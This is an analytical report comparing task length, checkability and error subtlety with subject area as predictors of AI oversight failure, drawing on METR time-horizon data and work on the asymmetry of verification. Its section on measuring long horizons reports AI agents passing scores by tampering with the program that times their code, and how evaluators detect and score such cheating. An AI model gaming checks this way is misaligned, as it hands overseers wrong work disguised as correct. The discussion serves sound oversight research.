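# When Oversight of AI Fails: Task Length and Checkability Compared with Subject Area

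## Two ways to predict where oversight will fail

Oversight of AI means that people judge whether an AI's work is acceptable and act on that judgment, alone or with the help of tools and other models. Examples include a programmer reviewing an AI's code change before accepting it and an editor sending an AI-drafted article back for correction. Someone who notices a fault but has no power to stop the work is not exercising oversight, because they can't act on their judgment.

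Reviewers often look only at the finished output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this misses many of the errors made by AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, and that people should also supervise the agent while it works. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the example of a string theory textbook to distinguish oversight of an output from oversight of the process that produced it. A reader can work through the textbook's claims, or ask who wrote it and what peer review it went through.

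Oversight fails when reviewers accept so much wrong work that their approval is no longer good evidence that the work is right. A single missed mistake is not a failure in this sense, because every reviewer misses some. The acceptable error rate depends on the stakes, so a rate that a team tolerates in throwaway scripts would be far too high for drug doses.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes "scalable oversight" as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, said in the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that as AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. If he is right, people who plan for oversight want to know where AI will first outgrow human checking. They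 usually compare subject areas, asking whether this will happen in mathematics before medicine, or in software before law. A rival view is that the kind of task is a better predictor than its subject area.

### Four tasks, sorted twice

Suppose a company gives an AI two software jobs. In the first, the AI must make an existing function run faster. The function comes with a full test suite, a set of small programs that check that it still returns the right results, so the reviewer can run the tests and time the old and new versions in minutes. In the second, the AI must choose the architecture of a new system, including whether to build one large program or a dozen services that exchange messages, and whether to use one database or several. Because there is nothing to run yet, the reviewer has to reason from experience about future load, staffing and changes of plan, and may not learn whether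 the choice was good until the system has been in use for two years.

Suppose an AI must find the function y that satisfies dy/dt = 2y and equals 3 at t = 0, and it answers y = 3e^(2t). The derivative of that answer is 6e^(2t), which is twice y, and the answer equals 3 at t = 0, so it passes the check. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls this a bounded check because it confirms a candidate answer without reconstructing it, and a student who could not have found the solution can still carry it out. The mathematician John Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable where checking is far easier than solving.

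The other mathematical job is a literature review of methods for solving equations of this family. The reviewer must open the cited papers, see whether each one supports the sentence that cites it, and know the field well enough to notice a line of work the AI left out. Checking all this can take more work than writing the review did. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the same point about fact-checking every statement in an essay in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

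| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Make a function faster against a full test suite | Choose the architecture of a new system |
| **Mathematics** | Solve an equation and substitute the answer back | Write a literature review |

Sorting these tasks by subject (the rows) groups the fast function with the architecture, while sorting them by how well they can be checked (the columns) groups it with the equation. The two groupings lead to different decisions. A manager who has watched the AI solve a hundred equations correctly, and concludes that it is safe "in mathematics", will approve the literature review even though nobody can check it the way they checked the equations.

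Published discussions often mix the two approaches. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, classes all of coding and mathematics as easy to verify, arguing that one can run code and pass a proof to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. But Yang concedes that tests verify larger systems only "to an extent", and Lean cannot check a literature review. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, writes that domains differ in how much effort verification takes, but the examples given, such as a sudoku solution and a formalized proof, are single tasks. Carlsmith also speaks of domains but sorts them by how people evaluate the work: by seeing whether a number improved, by using experiments or formal methods to test a claim, or by doing little more than thinking about it. He finds all three in one field, alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended.

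Sorting by subject still has some merit, because fields differ on average in how well they correct mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) observes that science corrects its mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are hard to verify with confidence. Carlsmith makes a similar point about neuroscience and economics, where researchers often cannot run the experiments they would like. But both explain the difference by how testable the claims are, and testability also varies within a field. The two views disagree about whether the subject area matters for any other reason.

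### Three task features

In this report, a task feature is a property that tasks in any subject area can have. The rival view uses three such features to predict where oversight will fail.

**Task length** is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. The AI's own time is irrelevant: if an AI finishes in ten minutes what would take an engineer two days, the task is two days long. (Published "time horizons" of AI models use this unit.)

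**Checkability** is how easily and reliably a person can tell whether a finished piece of work is right. Easy-to-check tasks have a test or metric that is quick to run and hard to satisfy with wrong work. A test suite that covers a tenth of a function's behaviour meets only the first condition, because it runs quickly but a broken function can pass it. Hard-to-check tasks vary more. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify to dividing birds into ravens and everything else. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, a patient expert could check the literature review within a week, but nobody can check that soon how the architecture will hold up in its second year.

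**Error subtlety** is how unlikely a competent reviewer's ordinary check is to reveal an error that is present. It describes a single mistake, whereas checkability describes the whole task, and one task can contain both obvious and subtle mistakes. In the literature review, any competent reader would notice a paragraph about the wrong family of equations. The same reader might not notice that the review cites a real paper for a theorem but omits a condition the paper's proof requires.

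Task length, ease of checking and subject area don't always go together in practice. A long task may be easy to check. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A quick look won't show whether the site keeps private photographs private, however. A very short task may also be very hard to check. Wei points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

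A short task may also hide a subtle error. Suppose an AI writes a five-line database query to find the average amount a shop's customers spent last year, but the query leaves out every customer who bought nothing. The result looks plausible but is a fifth too high. A reviewer who only reads the query to see whether it makes sense will probably approve it, though comparing the number of customers before and after the query would reveal the error in a minute. The error is subtle even though the work is checkable, because reviewers don't ordinarily run the check that would catch it.

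### Measuring how much wrong work gets through

To compare tasks from different fields one needs a common measure of how badly oversight is doing. Let p be the share of the AI's work that is right, and let d be the detection rate, the share of the wrong work that reviewers catch. Assume for simplicity that reviewers never reject right work. Then they accept all of the right work, p, plus the wrong work they miss, (1 − p)(1 − d), and

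wrong share of accepted work = (1 − p)(1 − d) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.5, the AI gets 900 of 1,000 pieces of work right, and reviewers catch 50 of the 100 wrong ones. They accept the other 950, of which 50, or about 5%, are wrong. If the same reviewers check 1,000 harder pieces, of which the AI gets only half right, p falls to 0.5 while d stays at 0.5. They catch 250 of the 500 wrong pieces and accept the other 750, of which 250, or about 33%, are wrong.

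The reviewers were equally careful in both cases and caught the same proportion of the mistakes, yet their approval went from fairly good evidence that the work was correct to poor evidence. Approved work in the second case is more likely to be wrong than unreviewed work in the first, where 10% was wrong. To bring the error rate in approved work back down to 5%, the reviewers in the second case would have to catch about 94% of the errors instead of half.

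The same relation is easier to see in odds. Before review, the odds that work is wrong are (1 − p) to p, and review multiplies those odds by (1 − d), so a detection rate of one half always halves them. Oversight can therefore get worse because the AI makes more mistakes or because reviewers catch fewer of them, and the two look alike from outside.

Features of a task can affect either p or d. Length raises p if an AI errs more often on longer work, and it may also lower d because there is more to read. Poor checkability and subtle errors lower d. Poor checkability may also raise p, because people can use what they can check as a training signal. Wei proposes as a law that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, calls verifiability the most predictive feature of the new way of programming. Those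 claims are about what AI will be able to do, and they do not by themselves establish anything about oversight. If they hold, though, work that is hard to check will tend to contain more errors, and reviewers will tend to catch a smaller share of them.

Assuming that reviewers never reject correct work overstates how useful their review is. A reviewer who rejects half of all work by coin toss catches half of the errors, so d = 0.5, but also rejects half of the correct work. The share of accepted work that is wrong is therefore the same as it was before review. A detection rate reported without the false alarm rate can make useless review look effective.

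### A strong claim and a weak one

The rival view comes in two strengths, and evidence against one may leave the other standing.

The strong form of the claim is that a task's subject area adds nothing to a prediction of how much wrong work reviewers will accept, once one knows the task's length, its checkability and the subtlety of its likely errors. A two-day task in law and a two-day task in chemistry, equally checkable and with equally subtle errors, should then have the same wrong share of accepted work, apart from chance. The claim would be refuted if tasks that match on all three features repeatedly differed in that share by subject. Such a difference could arise if the AI had far more training material in one field than in another, which would shift p at equal length. It could also arise if one field were short of competent reviewers, so that the people doing the checking fell below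 the standard assumed in the definition of error subtlety.

Under the weak form, the three features only have to explain more of the differences in accepted errors than subject does. Subject can still have some influence of its own, so a single mismatched pair doesn't refute the weak form. A broad comparison would count against it if a forecaster who knew only the subject of each task predicted accepted errors at least as well as one who knew only the features. Such a comparison needs a wide range of tasks within every subject. If all the mathematics tasks are competition problems and all the law tasks are long briefs, subject will seem to predict accepted errors very well because it is correlated with length and checkability.

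Both forms also risk being true by definition. Error subtlety, the chance that an ordinary check misses an error, is nearly the same as 1 − d. If a researcher rates errors as subtle because reviewers missed them, the finding that reviewers miss subtle errors is circular. The ratings need an independent source. For instance, researchers could plant known errors and have one group of reviewers establish how hard they are to find before a different group does the review being studied. Researchers also need to determine how much effort a check takes and how reliable it is before they know how much wrong work got past it.

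## How task length is measured

Length is the easiest of the three task features to measure, because researchers can time people doing a task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses these times to express a model's ability in hours and minutes of human work. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, and later results appear in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

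### From timed people to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

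Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, then do the tasks while METR times them. For most tasks, METR pays them bonuses for finishing and for beating the others' times. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours.

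These people are new to the project, which slows them down considerably. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that METR lists as five hours long might take an insider half an hour.

Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, since the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. When a task is scored by degree, such as by how fast a program runs, METR sets the passing threshold at the level people reached, so an agent that gets most of the way there still fails.

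METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

log-odds of success = β × log2(h/t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The task length is t, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so success and failure are equally likely. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β, so the chance of success falls steeply when β is large.

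If a model has β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of four hours, then for an eight-hour task, log2(4/8) = −1 and the log-odds of success are −0.6, which is a success rate of about 35%. For a one-hour task, log2(4/1) = 2 and the log-odds are 1.2, or about 77%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31. Halving four hours 2.31 times gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes.

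The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found across models. A manager who reads that a model "has a four-hour horizon" could easily miss that it fails one in five 48-minute tasks.

A 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

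Length predicts success well on METR's tasks. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates, averaged across models. METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty, which is only partly true. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to METR's line elsewhere. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, although both grew tenfold.

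### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler curve. In his model, the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, whatever has happened before, just as a radioactive atom is as likely to decay in the next hour as it was in the last. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If half of the runs succeed at length h, a quarter succeed at 2h and an eighth at 3h:

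probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

With the same four-hour horizon, the two models give these success rates:

| Task length | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Ord's curve predicts higher success rates than the logistic curve on short tasks, with an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes, and much lower rates on long ones. It assumes a constant hazard, so every additional four hours of task length halves the success rate. On the logistic curve, the success rate falls by 29% in relative terms between four hours and eight, but by only 9% between 28 hours and 32.

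The constant-hazard model does not account for an agent that makes a mistake in the first hour and corrects it in the seventh. Agents have become better at correcting their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model.

Recovery does not always change the shape of the curve, though. If an agent immediately repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its risk per hour falls to a tenth but stays constant, and Ord's formula still holds with a horizon ten times as long. The assumption of constant risk fails when the chance of repair depends on how far the work has progressed. An agent that has spent three hours building good tests can use them to find its earlier mistakes, so it may be less likely to fail in the fourth hour than in the first. Risk can also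 rise over time if early mistakes accumulate and make later ones more likely.

Differences between tasks can also produce a flat curve, so a flat curve doesn't prove that agents recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent never recovers, and its half-life is 16 hours on half of the tasks at every length and one hour on the other half. Its average success rate would be 73% at one hour, 36% at eight hours and 12.5% at 32 hours, which is close to the logistic column of the table. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours suggest that tasks do differ in this way. Someone has to read the runs to learn how often agents recover.

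### The figures and their intervals

METR published most of the values below in January 2026, along with a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
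| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. Cotra gave the figure for Opus 4.6 two days after the correction. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

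The growth trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with an interval of 171 to 249 days. If the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the growth rate hardly changes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how human times were treated, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. When METR switched to its larger task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as the measured horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

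METR's most recent update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results depend on people judging the quality of the work, which the original method avoided.

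### Why long horizons are poorly measured

In January 2026 METR's set had 228 tasks, of which only 31 were eight hours or longer. If all 31 took exactly eight hours and β were 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be expected to succeed on about 20 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon on about 24. Doubling the horizon therefore adds only about four successes, a difference that could come from a few tasks that happen to suit a particular model or contain a fault.

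The lengths of the long tasks are doubtful. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the task lengths in the whole set come from an expert's judgment.

Even a measured time can be too short, because METR leaves out failed attempts. If one engineer finishes a task in six hours and two others give up after ten, METR records six hours. METR says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, which is a fair reason not to treat every failure as evidence that a task is hard. Still, when ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's published intervals also treat human times as exact, and allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%.

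Cheating is harder to correct for. An agent sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that times its code. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, different ways of scoring the cheating led to three incompatible horizons.

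A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A model makes 100 runs at eight-hour tasks. It honestly passes 30, honestly fails 30 and passes the other 40 by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%. If METR drops the 40 cheating runs, the rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. With β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 3, 8 or 21 hours, respectively.

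Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat. Dropping the runs where it cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If those runs count as successes, the horizon only describes how long a task can be before the model stops satisfying the scoring program. Failure seems the right score for people who plan oversight, because someone who asked for faster code and received a doctored timer has received wrong work. But this scoring works only when METR's reviewers notice the cheating, since each case they miss counts as a success and lengthens the horizon.

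### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had about three of the 16 and none had more than eight, whereas they thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. Length therefore leaves out something that matters even within METR's own set. (Horizons also differ by subject, in some cases by orders of magnitude.)

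Companies' records of their own work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The March figures were 23% and 13%. A logistic curve through the two October figures, with each placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring.

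The commentator Ramez Naam emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, which messiness could plausibly explain. Another limitation is that Naam compares the companies' data with an extrapolation, because METR had not measured the same models on its own tasks.

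How reliable an AI must be at a job depends partly on how well someone can check the result. One of the original study's lead authors warns, in a note for METR, that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate every task shorter than X. Some work that is critical or hard to verify is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. For a model with a four-hour horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 98% of the time is under three minutes on the logistic curve and seven minutes on Ord's.

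Neither number is very reliable. The same author estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could succeed on 99% of them at any length.

A time horizon measures what a model can do, but oversight also depends on what people can check. In the formula for accepted errors, the horizon helps to estimate p, the share of the AI's work that is right, but not d, the share of wrong work that reviewers catch. The model in the worked example has a four-hour horizon and gets 35% of eight-hour tasks right. If reviewers catch 95% of its wrong work on those tasks, about 8% of what they accept is wrong. If they catch only 20%, about 59% is wrong.

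An oversight horizon would be the task length beyond which a reviewer's approval is no longer good evidence that the work is right. To find it, researchers would have to give reviewers finished work of each length, some of it known to be wrong, and count how much of the wrong work the reviewers accept. METR's runs could supply some of that material, because a program has already scored them. But the Time Horizon 1.1 set includes only tasks that a program can score, which excludes much of the work that people find hardest to check.

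## What makes work cheap or expensive to check

METR can use a program to score a task only if someone has found a test that is quick to run and hard to cheat. In a July 2025 post, Wei explained why some tasks have such a test and others don't. He uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the difference between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking a solution.

### Wei's scale and the verifier's law

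Sudoku is at the end of Wei's scale where checking is easier than solving. A solver has to try many candidates, whereas a checker only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, is similar. Finding an answer can mean visiting hundreds of websites, but checking one only means searching to see whether it fits the question. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the searches and other tool calls that AI models made on questions of this kind. For most of them, checking an answer took fewer calls than finding it, and the difference was larger for harder questions.

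Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Wei's examples are adding two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing program. The fact-checked essay and the bison diet take longer to check than to produce.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Marking a competition mathematics problem takes seconds with an answer key. Test cases with good coverage let a programmer check code without reading it, and the exercise site LeetCode grades submissions this way. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a checker can use a list of famous ones to confirm many answers, but still has to look up anyone who isn't on it.

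Wei's "verifier's law" links ease of checking to ease of training, and it includes a prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks how good the solution is.
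- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly generates and scores candidate solutions, has worked on this problem.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that didn't meet them would be unlikely to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with, and AI's success on the others can't show that checkability was the cause.

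Oversight is also less demanding than training in some ways. Training needs a very large number of checks, so each one must be fast. A reviewer who has to approve one bridge design can spend a week on it, and only has to decide whether it is acceptable, not rank it against other designs. Many tasks that are too slow to check for training are therefore still practical to oversee. But oversight depends at least as much as training on agreement about what counts as good work, and on a check that measures it accurately. Random errors in a training signal can average out over many attempts, but a reviewer often has only one piece of work to judge.

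### Running a test, reading the work, waiting for the result

People check work in three main ways. They can test it, for example by running a test suite or comparing it with an answer key. They can read it and follow its reasoning. Or they can observe the result, either by waiting for it or by reproducing it.

Work in one subject can need more than one kind of check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a version that Lean could check. Mathematicians had to read the others. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reported that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible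 that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the result is new and important. Translating a proof into Lean also takes work. OpenAI said its model needed 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the argument took another 17, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported.

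Reproducing a result can take as much work as the original research. Raffel writes in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* that an ideal review of a machine-learning paper would involve reimplementing the algorithms and rerunning the experiments. Most reviewers read the paper quickly and take its claims at face value, because anything more takes too much time. A fabricated table of results could pass that kind of review if the numbers looked plausible.

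Waiting for results may take very little work from the reviewer, but hiring more reviewers won't shorten the wait. Suppose an AI designs one system architecture a month, and it takes two years of use to tell whether a design is good. The company will have about two dozen designs in use before it can judge the first.

### When a reviewer runs out of time

A simple model illustrates why length matters so much when checking means reading. Suppose that reading takes a fraction r of the time a skilled person would need to do the task, and that the reviewer has B hours. A task of length t then takes rt hours to read, so the reviewer can read all of it only if

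t ≤ B/r.

If review takes a quarter as long as the task (r = 0.25) and the reviewer has two hours (B = 2 hours), the reviewer can fully check tasks of up to eight hours. A test that runs in ten minutes has no such limit, because it takes ten minutes whether the task was one hour long or a hundred.

The reviewer can read all of the work on tasks of up to eight hours, but only half of a 16-hour task and a quarter of a 32-hour one. If each wrong piece of work contains one mistake, equally likely to be anywhere, and she notices 80% of the mistakes in what she reads, she catches 80% of wrong work up to eight hours, 40% at 16 hours and 20% at 32. The table compares her with a test that catches 80% of wrong work at every length. The AI is the one from the earlier example, with a four-hour horizon on the logistic curve.

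| Task length | Share of the AI's work that is right | Wrong share of accepted work, by reading | Wrong share of accepted work, by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 27% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 67% | 40% |
| 32 hours | 14% | 83% | 55% |

Even with the test, oversight gets worse as tasks get longer, because the AI fails more often. When reviewers check the work by reading it, they also catch a smaller share of the failures as length increases. Longer tasks therefore weaken oversight most where reading is the only check.

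The value of r in this example is close to one real average. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review it, which makes r about 0.27. At that ratio, a two-hour review budget would cover tasks of up to about 7.4 hours. Both averages are rough, because the experts reported their own working times and the review times came from graders who were comparing finished work rather than searching it for mistakes.

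The same ratio limits how much time AI can save. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that if experts review every output, GPT-5 can make them at most 3.6 times as fast, however good its work is. Patwardhan and colleagues' own estimate, which includes the time experts spend redoing unsatisfactory work, is a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times.

Sometimes r may be much higher. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing another person's 200-line script takes more effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it, and that this gets worse with complexity. With r = 1.25, a two-hour review budget would cover tasks of only 1.6 hours, and the reviewer would save time by doing them herself. If r is 0.25 for a one-hour task and doubles whenever the length quadruples, the same budget would cover full review of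 tasks up to four hours long, instead of the eight hours it would cover if r stayed at 0.25.

A reviewer's hours also have to cover many tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its engineers to double their output. The share of code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. The model above assumes that every task gets its two hours, which is optimistic for a company like this one.

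A reviewer may also stop early because further reading isn't worth the time. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding a mistake within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find a mistake that is there. A missed mistake costs c minutes later on, and a mistake found now takes R minutes to repair. If the reviewer minimises the total time lost, the share of all work that goes out with a mistake is

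κ / (c − R),

provided the AI's own error rate is higher than that. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, it is about 0.85%. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a better AI saves checking time without reducing the number of mistakes that get through. Making the work quicker to check does reduce it.

If the reviewer has to read everything, κ probably grows with length. For work eight times as long, with κ = 40 minutes, the share rises to 6.8% unless missed mistakes also do more harm. Real reviewers may not behave this way. When Lijo tested AI reviewers on financial summaries, nearly all checked either every figure or none.

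### The cost of writing a test

Tests take time to write. If a test suite takes ten hours to write and saves two hours of reading each time it's used, it makes up for the writing time after five uses, ignoring the time it takes to run. LeetCode can spread the writing time over everyone who attempts an exercise, but a company that needs a single system architecture can't.

AI could also write the tests, but then someone has to know whether the tests are good. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes applying a specification from writing one from scratch. It cites several studies in which test suites written by language models were too weak or misaligned to be reliable checks.

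A test can also be too strict. *Veritas* (2026) describes a task about protein sequences for which AI agents had to write a checking program without seeing the answer. Qwen Code, a coding agent, fitted a rule to the example sequences, used it to predict the answer, and wrote a program that accepted only that prediction. The prediction was wrong, so the program rejected the only correct answer. Veritas's own program checked only the format and the cysteines, one kind of amino acid. It accepts the right answer but would also accept a wrong one that passed those checks.

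A test therefore doesn't remove the eight-hour limit by itself. Longer work usually does more, so a test that covered all of a small program may cover only a tenth of a large one. Wrong work can pass in either case, but more of it will pass with the large program if nobody extends the test.

### The dispute over whether checking is easier than doing

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes an argument often made by people who expect AI oversight to go well, that checking work is generally easier than doing it. The paper traces this intuition to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking may well be easier than solving within NP, but because the class is defined by ease of checking, this doesn't show that checking is easier for other problems.

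The post's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts, so there is no general way to check an answer.

One commenter objected that a reviewer doesn't have to accept arbitrary answers. If the job is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a 12-inch pile is easy to make and approve. Only a pile barely over six inches requires precise instruments, and the reviewer can send it back and ask for a taller one. Likewise, she can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal languages, makes the related point that whoever has to recognise a sentence can't choose it, so the difficulty of the job depends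 on the sentence they are given.

Another participant replied that checking becomes hard mainly when the producer may be an adversary, or when the checker must consider every possible input. Asking for a clearer answer helps little if the producer is trying to fool the reviewer. Software security has both problems, since a program must withstand every input an attacker might try, and a malicious programmer can put all his effort into hiding one weakness.

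The first commenter accepted that hidden flaws are hard to find but argued that they are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out. People could then use one AI to look for flaws in another's work and judge only the flaws it reports. This would raise the detection rate, but a third participant noted that after fixing every reported flaw, the reviewer still wouldn't know whether any remained. To find out, she would need to know how often the first AI misses flaws.

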